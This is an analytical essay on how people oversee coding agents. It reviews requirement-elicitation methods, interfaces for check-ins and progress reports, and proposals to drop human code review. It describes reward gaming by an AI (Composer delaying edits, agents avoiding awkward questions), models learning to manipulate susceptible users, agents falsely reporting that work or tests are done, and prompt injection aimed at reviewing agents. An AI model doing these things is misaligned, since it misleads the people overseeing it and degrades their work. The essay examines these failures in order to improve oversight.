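The score doesn't penalise a document for including features the user never wanted. Suppose a site has 50 hidden requirements. A document with 40 items that meets 30 of the requirements scores 0.60. One with 200 items that meets 35 scores 0.70, although it would have the coding agent build about 165 things nobody asked for. This is a serious gap in a measure of oversight, because every unwanted feature is more code for somebody to check. The agent's instructions also encourage long documents by calling for an "advanced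 and complete" solution.

Language models played all three roles in the main experiment. DeepSeek-R1 was the user, a version of Qwen3 was the expert, and the model in the middle was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three possible judges largely agreed with one another (agreement scores of 0.87 to 0.90), and human annotators found only 0.5% of the scoring items unreasonable. A human expert might still have scored the documents differently.

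The simulated user is a bigger concern. Human annotators agreed on 72% of a set of test questions, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their shared answers only 68% of the time. The simulated user also had access to the complete hidden document, whereas a real founder often hasn't thought about half of the topics. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on other tasks and found that the simulated users were excessively cooperative, which inflated agents' success rates.

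### What the 54% gain compares

The paper's headline result is a 54% improvement in alignment. The full results give a more modest picture:

| Model | Its coding tool, with no questions | Free dialogue | Requirement tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

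The 54% is the gain over free dialogue with Gemini, from 0.359 to 0.554. That baseline is weak because free dialogue with Gemini did worse than asking the user nothing. The gain over Gemini CLI is about 19%. With Claude, the tree beat Claude Code by about 3.5%, a difference of 0.021 that could easily be chance with 37 test cases. The evidence for the method is strongest with GPT-5, where the tree beat free dialogue by 33% and Codex by 39%.

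The coding tools also had only the vague request, while the tree method could consult a user who knew the hidden requirements, and those answers would be expected to help. Free dialogue is therefore the fairer comparison in principle. Its poor scores fit the findings of *From Chat to Interview* (2026), which reports that it is often hard to uncover implicit requirements systematically through free-form chat with a language model.

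The 54% gain may also be due to an error. Most of the published overall scores match the plain average of the five section scores, but the two Gemini scores used to calculate the gain don't. Averaging Gemini's section scores gives 0.403 and 0.528, which would make the gain 31%. No single weighting of the five sections produces both published scores, although the weights could have varied between test cases. *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, still gives 54% in its abstract.

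That abstract also describes the documents as "expert-level". The highest score in the table leaves a third of the hidden requirements unmet, and the experiment did not compare the documents with any that an expert had written or steered. The results support the narrower claim that structured questions recover more of a user's wishes than free conversation does.

### Websites, parts of the method and one human user

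To test whether better documents lead to better software, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from documents written with and without the method. With the method, the score rose from 0.338 to 0.656 when the same model judged the sites, but only from 0.453 to 0.520 when people did. The two sets of scores may not cover the same sites, because the human judges scored only those that ran successfully. Even so, the human scores are a much better guide to what a customer would notice than a model's scores for its own work. By the human judges' count, sites built with the method still met only about half of the requirements.

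Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using GPT-5 and two sections of the document:

| Version | Product overview | Core functions |
|---|---|---|
| Free dialogue | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Closed questions, no revision of the tree | 0.710 | 0.623 |
| Closed questions, o4-mini revising the tree | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| Closed questions, GPT-5 revising the tree | 0.721 | 0.764 |

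Revising the tree seems to matter more than closed questions alone, at least for core functions. The main results give free dialogue a score of 0.676 on that section, not 0.576. If 0.676 is right, closed questions alone made the section worse, and the whole benefit came from revising the tree. Revising it doesn't require the strongest model, since the smaller o4-mini did about as well as GPT-5.

Only one human used the system, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as the participant answered more questions, and the participant reported that the method allowed "detailed and in-depth control". But the researchers supplied the requirements, and no second person tried the same cases with free dialogue.

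One of the ten cases was a tool that monitors how fast a website loads. The agent offered a recommended answer to each of three questions, and the user replied "recommended" to two of them. The hidden document called for a command-line tool and a way for other programs to fetch the data, and the finished document had neither. Accepting a recommendation is often sensible for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it means the agent makes the decision while the record shows the user's approval.

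### Who reads the requirements document?

The procedure ends when the model has written the document. The user has approved many small pieces by then, but the procedure has no step for reviewing the whole document.

In one published example, the agent asked which payment method the user preferred, and the user chose Alipay. The finished document listed Alipay, WeChat Pay, credit cards, Apple Pay and, in some areas, payment on delivery. Zhou and colleagues present this as a balance between the user's preference and expert practice, and most shops probably want several payment methods. But a user who only answered the questions wouldn't know that the document specified four others besides Alipay.

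Adding a final review would help only if people read the document. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 developers who have agents code from specifications, which an agent usually drafted too. Eight of them had built tools for this way of working. Most of the other 13 read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications as a team.

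Public projects also show few signs of shared review. In the 266 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have read and discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures don't show how carefully anyone read them.

Length and technical detail make these documents harder to read. A language model classified 77.6% of the specifications as including implementation details, often with the names of functions or files. The Fudan documents also include technical detail. The one for the website monitor refers to "p95 TTFB", a measure of how long a server takes to start responding, which a founder without technical training could hardly check.

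Some interviewees found out what they wanted by reading a draft and seeing how an agent had understood them. One read each specification while asking "is that what I want?" Users who only pick answers from lists may miss this benefit.

A short review page could combine the two approaches by marking each requirement as the user's own choice, a recommendation they accepted, or something the model added. The user could then skim their own choices and spend most of the time on the additions, which they have never seen. Nobody has tested this, and it would still depend on the model labelling its additions accurately.

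### When an early answer is wrong

Each answer affects later questions, which saves the user time. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the record of preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding or bias, so that the system can "converge on an incorrect objective in a stable but undesirable way".

Scalable Interactive Oversight gives an example of a Spanish-language news site that shows how this could start. The agent asked which readers mattered most, and the user put professionals first. It then asked where to invest to appeal to them, and the user picked data journalism. The agent's summary made data journalism the core focus of the site and added a slogan, "Verifiable truth. Every story backed by data." In the hidden document, data journalism was only one of four main functions, alongside live video, fact-checking, and news channels that included sport and entertainment. Later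 questions could have corrected the balance, but the agent already had that summary in its record when it asked them.

Closed questions can also contain assumptions. Suppose the agent reaches the leaf on removed members before the one on pricing. It asks whether the company should charge for the days a departing member used, for the whole month, or not at all. Every option assumes that the company charges per member. The founder picks the first with a confidence of 0.9, and the agent records that members pay by the day. The model revising the tree then deletes the pricing leaf because the matter looks settled. The price is wrong in the same way as before, but the document now shows that the founder approved it.

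To guard against misunderstandings, the agent should explain more when the user's confidence is low and ask from time to time whether its questions cover what the user cares about. In one example, a user was unsure how to check reviews before publication, and the agent asked again from a different angle. These safeguards depend on the user having doubts, and the founder in the pricing example has none. An option such as "this question assumes something wrong" would be easy to add.

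Correcting a mistake later is also awkward because the instructions keep finished leaves unchanged. A later answer can contradict an earlier one without reopening it. The model that writes the document is told to avoid conflicts but has no rule for choosing between the two answers. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical areas, which need stronger guarantees and expert oversight.

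### Training the agent on "don't care"

The researchers also used the answers to train the agent that asks the questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for its output and adjusts to earn more. The user reward is

$$UR(S_{j,i}) = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{|S_{j,i}|} \mathbb{I}[f^t = \text{DontCare}]}{|S_{j,i}|}$$

where $S_{j,i}$ is the conversation at leaf $i$ for request $j$, $|S_{j,i}|$ is its number of turns, and $f^t$ is the user's answer at turn $t$. If the user answers "don't care" to two questions out of five, the reward is −0.4. The best possible reward is zero. Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate it, so in principle a company could train the agent on its customers' ordinary use.

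A second version added two rewards from an expert judge, one for each leaf that improved coverage of the hidden requirements and one for the final alignment score. These require a list of what the user really wants, which a company wouldn't have for a new customer. The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on two of the five sections and then tested it on all five:

| Training | Score in the training set-up | Score with GPT-5 writing the document and revising the tree |
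|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.527 | 0.616 |
| User reward only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and expert rewards | 0.559 | 0.659 |

Training with the user reward alone raised the score by only 0.009. The gain shrinks to 0.004 if the starting score is 0.532, as another table in the paper reports and the section scores support. On the three sections left out of training, the average fell from 0.500 to 0.487 in the training set-up, though it rose slightly with GPT-5. Adding the expert rewards produced a clearer improvement.

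The simulation also made the user reward look more informative than it would be in practice. The simulated user was told to answer "don't care" to anything outside the hidden document, so avoiding that answer was almost the same as asking about requirements on the scoring list. A real person might say "don't care" because they are tired or don't see why the question matters.

An agent could earn a perfect reward without learning much about the user. It could ask only obvious questions, such as whether customers should be able to log in, or end each conversation after one safe question. It could also ask questions that nobody understands, because the formula doesn't penalise "don't know". The number of turns fell during training, which the researchers interpret as greater efficiency. That is plausible, because alignment scores on the trained sections rose over the same period, but an agent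 that had learned to avoid awkward topics would also ask fewer questions.

Avoiding awkward topics would be the most harmful of these habits. Suppose most founders answer "don't care" when asked what happens to a removed member's documents, because they are thinking about sales. The agent would learn from the reward to stop asking, even though it is one of the most important questions about the team plan.

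Cursor, a commercial coding tool, trains its Composer model on real use, with a reward based on users' behaviour, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. An agent can therefore learn to ask too many questions or too few, depending on what the reward penalises.

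Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of gaming harder to get away with, because they complain when the tool stops being useful. The argument is reasonable for missing edits, which programmers notice quickly, but much weaker for a missing question, because the founder doesn't know the agent should have asked it.

Another risk is that the agent learns to treat some users differently. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when the models could see the relevant traits. The Fudan agent sees how confident each user is, so it could learn to steer unsure users towards its recommendations. This would produce very few "don't care" answers.

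Judging questions by their effect on the program might be safer. *CONTRA* (2026) generates many possible questions, keeps those whose answers would change how the software behaves, and asks them within a fixed budget. The choice between charging per team and per member would pass that test, but so would some trivial choices. A person or model would still have to decide which differences matter.

### From answers to working code

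Zhou and colleagues say their work doesn't fully study how to supervise code. They suggest that the questioning agent could later stand in for the user, sending faulty code back to the coding agent and reopening the requirements when the code goes beyond them. They haven't tested this, and an agent that had misunderstood the user would apply the same misunderstanding to the code.

A later benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that early questions improve software. It adapted 100 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agents asked a simulated client free-form questions, not closed ones from a tree, and then built the software without further help. A job counted as a success only if the software passed every acceptance test.

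| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request and the project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

These gains are far larger than those in the website experiment, and they come from tests of working code. They show that recent models still can't guess what a client wants. Any requirements document also has a limit, since agents failed at least a quarter of the jobs even with every requirement in writing. When the same agents could also ask questions while coding, they did worse, at 26% and 13%.

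The simulated clients were again more dependable than real ones, because a second model checked every reply before the agent saw it, whereas real clients have no such check. The second model sent back 561 of the 4,418 replies, and nearly half of those went from wrong to right.

The agents also stopped asking questions too soon. When they ended the conversation, the nine models tested had obtained full information on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average. A requirement tree might help if it covers the right topics, because the agent would have to finish them all before stopping, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), another test of models as interviewers, also found that models uncover only a limited share of the requirements that users leave unstated.

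An agent may understand a requirement and still build it incorrectly. In SWE-Clar, for 6% to 8% of the requirements, each model explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed its tests. One agent stated that the program should reject malformed data, then wrote code that converted some of that data into a valid empty list. The team plan could fail in the same way if the document states that removed members lose access at once but the access check still lets them in. The founder's answer would still be useful because somebody could turn it into an acceptance test before the coding agent starts, so the agent would have to pass a test it hadn't chosen.

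Some requirements can't go into such a test because the client hasn't thought of them yet. In the real Upwork conversations behind the benchmark, clients revealed about 69% of their later requirements in the first quarter of the exchange and the other 31% after that.

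## When and in what form to ask the developer: Hedwig, AgentClick and Project Progress Desk

Developers reveal some of what they want only after work has begun, so an agent has to ask them some questions during the run. Each question takes attention, and a developer with four agents running has little to spare. An interface can waste that attention by showing questions too often or in a form that takes too long to understand.

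A good test of any design is how it handles two failures. The agent may never ask a question it needs to ask, such as whether the team plan charges per team or per member, or it may report progress incorrectly, such as by saying "removed members lose access" when they don't.

### The cost of an interruption

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention. According to an article by Hyrax on Anthropic's later tests, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

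Anthropic used its test results to justify making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, people can be expected to pay less attention after 50 similar prompts. Since a classifier can recognise dangerous commands, it makes sense to let software handle most commands and ask the developer only what a person must decide, such as how much the company wants to charge.

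*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants typically looked back through the steps for the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. However, these were general computer tasks, and agents made far more mistakes then than they do now.

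A simpler model shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes $c$ minutes, the agent makes a serious mistake every $m$ minutes on average, and the developer checks every $t$ minutes. If each check reveals any mistake made since the last one, and the agent has to redo whatever it did after the mistake, the cost per minute of agent work is roughly

$$C(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2m}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad t^* = \sqrt{2cm}$$

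If a check takes three minutes and the agent makes a mistake every 150 minutes, the best interval between checks is 30 minutes. If the agent improves to one mistake every 600 minutes, the best interval is 60 minutes, so cutting mistakes to a quarter only halves the number of checks.

This formula gives the agent's time the same weight as the developer's. If a minute of the developer's time is worth four of the agent's, the best interval doubles. The formula also assumes that checks catch mistakes. A developer who sees only a list of edited files could miss the pricing decision at every check.

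### Agents that don't ask

Permission prompts don't address the problems that most often make developers step in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky commands. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

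But an agent can pause at an ambiguity only if it notices it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each altered to contain three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. Agents could ask a simulated person about the gaps. On the programming tasks, the four models tested solved 67% to 85% with full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it.

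Much of that drop comes from the test's design, because an agent could pass only by resolving every gap. An agent with an independent one-in-three chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four about 1% of the time. The share of gaps found is more informative, but it was also low, at 24% to 36%. The models also asked many irrelevant questions. Newer agents may do better, since the models tested were from spring 2026 and training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results.

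The agent usually had to explore before it could see the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the request. However, the agents tested by Li and colleagues did worse when they could also ask while coding. Both results are consistent with having the agent read the project first, then ask, then write code. For the team plan, it could ask about pricing after opening `billing/prices.py` and seeing that the code supports only one price per account.

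The wording of a question matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) ranks strategies for clarifying questions in software work and gives the highest rank to those that refer to something the user can share, observe or produce. "Is this invoice for a team of five correct?" is therefore probably a better question than "Which billing granularity should I use?"

### Hedwig: permission that changes with experience

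Hedwig is a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask and when to continue. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 people, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common fear, shared by 13, was of subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. It is hard to limit check-ins to milestones and also catch subtle bugs, because a quick look at a milestone will miss them.

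A developer can give Hedwig rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or as guidance, then asks the developer to confirm its interpretation. Separate software enforces hard constraints, such as "Never write to files under config/prod/", regardless of what the language model decides. Hedwig adds guidance, such as "Reuse existing validation helpers", to the model's prompt when it seems relevant.

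If no hard constraint settles the matter, Hedwig scores each action the agent proposes. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

The $x_i$ are 13 features of the action, including the size of the diff, the type of change, how much of the system it could affect, whether it concerns security, earlier approvals and denials of similar actions, and the model's confidence. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ start from the designers' assumptions, and Hedwig adjusts them after each decision. In the published walkthrough, the score has these effects:

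| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The agent continues, and the action appears only in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The agent continues, and Hedwig marks the action for inspection afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | The agent stops and asks |

Hedwig is less likely to ask about a minor file in later sessions after five approvals of changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after three denials. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as billing, without resetting the rest. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some support for personalising the threshold this way. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

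The middle band is surprisingly wide. Because Hedwig learns from approvals and denials, its score is in effect an estimate of the chance that the developer would approve. At 0.3, the developer would probably say no, yet the agent continues and Hedwig reports the action later. That may be reasonable in the walkthrough, where the developer had asked for fewer interruptions and a local edit is easy to reverse. But Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether an action can be undone.

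The evaluation used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. Hedwig learned each developer's preferences from 20 made-up decisions by that developer, replayed three times. Claude Code received the same preferences in written instructions. Another language model judged which changes needed a check-in.

| Invented developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
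|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes to what a function accepts as input, although its instructions told it to ask about such changes. This is a good reason to enforce important rules outside the model. The evaluation provides little other evidence. It had one run per condition and no human participant, and the cautious developer got only two more check-ins than the permissive one. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and plan a controlled study with developers.

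A more basic concern is that Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. The approval rate seen in Claude Code is 97%, so a typical user could reach that threshold just by approving prompts out of fatigue. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help it distinguish trust from fatigue. But if the developer reads the faulty access check, finds it plausible and approves it, Hedwig will count the approval as evidence that similar changes are safe.

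Hedwig is also less likely to ask when the model is confident, and the weight on confidence rose for every invented developer in the paper. This makes Hedwig less likely to catch a decision the agent should have asked about, such as per-member pricing, because the agent may have been quite confident in its choice. A hard constraint on `billing/prices.py` would force a check-in, but the developer would have to think of adding it first.

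Another published weight seems to have changed in the wrong direction. Training on the cautious developer raised the weight on risky types of change, which by the paper's definition makes approval more likely, while training on the permissive developer lowered it. This may be a labelling error, but somebody should resolve it before anyone relies on the scores.

Hedwig offers some protection against a wrong progress report because it runs the project's tests before accepting a change as complete, so an agent couldn't just claim that they passed. The agent could still claim that removed members lose access, since none of those tests covers removed members.

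### AgentClick: a page for each kind of work

In a terminal, a question reaches the developer in the same stream of text as the agent's reasoning and tool output. AgentClick moves the question to a web page whose layout depends on what the agent submits for review. According to *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026), the agent sends a proposal and waits while the person approves it, edits it or asks for part of it to change.

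- **Plans** appear as cards, one per step, which the user can edit, reorder or delete before the run.
- **Code** appears as a diff with an explanation and a list of affected files. The user can open the whole file, approve individual blocks of changes and comment on lines.
- **Memory** has a page showing what the agent has loaded from earlier sessions and what it proposes to save.
- **Trajectories** appear as a sequence of tool calls, with failures and recoveries highlighted.

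When users comment on a step in a trajectory, AgentClick saves the advice for use in similar tasks. It also saves the reason a user gives for an edit. VibeTrace writes skills from forks and comments for the same purpose, but AgentClick lets the user see and change the saved text directly.

The memory page may be the most useful of these for oversight. When a conversation gets too long, an agent condenses it and continues from the summary. For the team plan, the summary might list "teams pay per member" as a decision, and the agent would then treat its own guess as a fact. AgentClick shows the developer the summary before saving it, which gives them a chance to notice that nobody made that decision.

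However, AgentClick connects to agents through written instructions and relies on the agent to identify which steps are important enough to submit for review. If the agent doesn't treat pricing as a choice, the developer gets no question. Hedwig's hard constraints are stronger in this respect. AgentClick's saved advice is also only text in the agent's context, and the TellOnce experiment showed that models often fail to follow such text.

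The evidence for AgentClick consists of three walkthroughs, with no user study. In one, Claude Code planned the training of an image classifier. In the terminal, it asked the user to choose between two software frameworks without showing the later steps. AgentClick showed the whole plan, and the user added an instruction to save progress every ten epochs (passes through the training data). The other two walkthroughs concerned emails. None of the three tested code review or included a false report. The code page shows the agent's explanation beside the diff, which might make a false claim about removed members look more credible. A developer who looked for a supporting test on the trajectory page could see that there was none.

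### Project Progress Desk: receipts for many projects

With AgentClick, the developer reviews one piece of work at a time. A developer with dozens of projects first has to decide which one to open. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Project Progress Desk puts each project on one row with a progress bar, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Project Progress Desk*, explain. One agent drafts a checklist and gives each item a weight. The agents doing the work then file short receipts, each containing a result, its supporting files, anything blocking the work and the next step. The Desk accepts a receipt only if:

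1. its items are on the current checklist
2. its files are inside the project
3. the files match their hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents.

If a supporting file changes later, the Desk keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

Progress is the weighted sum

$$P = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $w_i$ is an item's share of the project and $f_i$ is the fraction completed. In the demonstration, one item counts for 30% of a project and requires 30 experimental runs. When an agent files a receipt for six more runs, the project gains $30 \times 6/30 = 6$ points and moves from 58.4% to 64.4%. The dark part of the bar represents work with receipts. A lighter part represents an agent's earlier estimate, so the user can see how much of the total is a guess.

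This is a sensible defence against agents that claim to be finished when parts are missing or broken. In the same survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said they often met this problem. On the Desk, a project can't reach 100% until every item has passed and someone has accepted it. One real hardware project had passed all 30 component checks but stood at 25%, because integration and other work remained.

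The Desk is much weaker when the evidence isn't relevant to the claim. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the agent filed the receipt, but not whether the file supports the claim. For the team plan, an agent could attach a genuine log of 142 passing tests to the item "access rules work", and the progress bar would rise even if removed members could still open documents. A separate item for removed members would stay empty until somebody tested that case, so the quality of the checklist matters more than the hash check.

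The Desk lists pending decisions, so it can also miss a question that an agent never asked. An agent that has already guessed a price, for example, won't report that a pricing decision is pending. In one workspace of 36 projects, ten were blocked or waiting for a decision. A busy user would reasonably leave the other 26 alone, but any of them could contain such a guess. A checklist item such as "the founder has confirmed the price" would prevent this if the agent drafting the list, or a person checking it, thinks of pricing.

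Agents also have to recognise when they are stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that keep trying after they have enough evidence that they are blocked from agents that hand over a problem they could still fix. On the Desk, the first kind's project would appear to have no news, and the second kind would take the user's attention unnecessarily.

About 30 members of the developers' own lab have used the Desk since September 2026. The public demonstration uses 30 simulated projects and lasts three to five minutes. Ye and colleagues plan to compare the Desk with an ordinary project table, but nobody has yet measured whether the Desk helps people find blocked projects faster or spot a misleading receipt.

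### Matching the display to the task

A progress bar can show the developer where to look, but not whether a page looks right or a price is correct. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent should choose what to present based on the task and the user. For a website, it could show the rendered page, so that a person can judge the design at a glance. For a data pipeline, which moves and transforms data in several steps, it could write a short summary of those steps, including how it handled missing values. They offer this as a direction for research and leave open how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers.

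The argument is convincing for the team plan, where each part needs something different. A screenshot of the payment page would immediately show the per-member price, even to a founder who can't read code, but it would show nothing about the access check. To test that, the agent could run the program as an owner, a current member, a removed member and an outsider, then show which of them could open a document. The developer would see within seconds that the removed member got in. A summary of a data pipeline's steps is weaker evidence, because it is the agent's own description. The summary would be better if it included figures that software calculates from the data, such as row counts before and after each step.

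Google's Antigravity already offers several such displays, which it calls artifacts. Google's documentation defines these as anything the agent creates to do its work or to communicate it to the user. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes an implementation plan and a task list before coding, diffs during coding, and a walkthrough afterwards, which may include screenshots or a recording of the agent using the finished program. Users can comment on all of these, much as they would on a shared document. In the guide's example, a user comments on a screenshot that the blue theme should be orange, and the agent changes it and updates the walkthrough. According to Google's launch announcement, the agent takes in comments without stopping work. As with Tidewave's queued comments, this avoids interrupting the agent, but a correction may come too late.

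Antigravity gives the developer two good chances to catch the pricing decision, in the plan and in a screenshot of the payment page. Whether they take either depends partly on the settings. Users can choose "Always Proceed", under which the agent never asks for review, or "Agent Decides", which leaves the timing to the agent. Google also offers a "Fast" mode for simple jobs, which skips the plan. When the code arrives, the user can click "Accept all" without looking at the details.

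A recording is better evidence than a written claim because it shows the program running. But the agent chooses what to record, and a recording of somebody joining a team doesn't show what happens when they leave.

The display can also be wrong about more basic facts. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that the tool presented seven file changes for review, including two new files, then claimed success without writing the changes to disk or running the tests. This single account doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A check like the Desk's, which reads the files, should catch the missing files, but the interface would have to start the tests itself and display the result directly to catch the missing test run.

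## Accepting code that no person reads

Even a display matched to the task needs somebody to look at it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that nobody should have to review most code changes. Monperrus is a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. His position paper, published in June, draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

### The case against routine reading

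Monperrus argues that agents can serve four usual goals of code review at lower cost than people can: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes to its software. A person mostly sees a diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests, and the history of every function involved. It can then fix the faults it finds, rerun the tests, and explain the change to anyone who asks.

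Many companies have agents write code and require a person to approve it. Monperrus calls this a dead end. Reviewers approve because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long, so the approval is a formality. The queue of code awaiting review also grows as agents write more.

Much of the evidence on human reviewers supports this. In the experiments described earlier, people missed many planted bugs and silent defects, and they blocked far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic classifier did.

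The argument about cost is that agents leave fewer faults for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as before. In the earlier calculation for the team plan, there was a 5% chance of the access fault, and a 16-hour reading would find it half the time. On that fault alone, the reading paid only if the loss would exceed 640 hours of work. If a reviewing agent first catches 80% of such faults, the remaining chance is 1%, and the break-even loss rises to

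$$\frac{16}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

The half-hour test with a removed member would still be worth running if the loss it could prevent exceeded 50 hours. So the argument is strong against reading all the code, but much weaker against a check aimed at a known risk. It also assumes that people are no better at finding the faults agents miss than at finding other faults.

### Review by exception

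Under the proposal, an agent that did not write the code reviews every change. The change merges if it passes the tests, security scans and review. A person steps in only when the reviewing agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a risk threshold. Monperrus would keep people involved in major architectural decisions, security-critical or regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent can access.

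A fixed threshold would work fairly well for the team plan. A rule that a person must see any change to `documents/access.py` or `billing/prices.py` would send both faults to the developer and accept the email template without review. The developer would still need help to spot the faults.

Relying on the agent's uncertainty would work less well, because a reviewing agent given the same one-line instruction may find per-member pricing reasonable. The price depends on a requirement no agent has seen, which is one of Monperrus's exceptions, but somebody has to notice that the requirement is missing before the exception can apply.

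Monperrus acknowledges that a language model may silently approve a faulty change and suggests requiring several agents to agree. That would catch more faults but also block more sound changes. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, about 27% of sound changes will go to a person.

The paper also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a reviewer catches a particular fault 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that can resubmit unchanged code until it passes will need 3.3 attempts on average. The system should therefore keep earlier objections open until somebody resolves them.

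Prompt injection is another problem. An attacker can hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The best example so far of people accepting a huge generated repository without reading it comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 working years.

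Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The claimed proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking.

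A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
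2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers, there is also a mathematical guarantee that they never pass an invalid proof, provided that set theory itself is sound.

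Using several checkers matters because Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking. The checkers also worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the repository couldn't have interfered with them.

### What people still had to inspect

Nobody had to follow the argument to know that it was correct, but people did have to read the claim. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is

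$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}: \quad \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\implies\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

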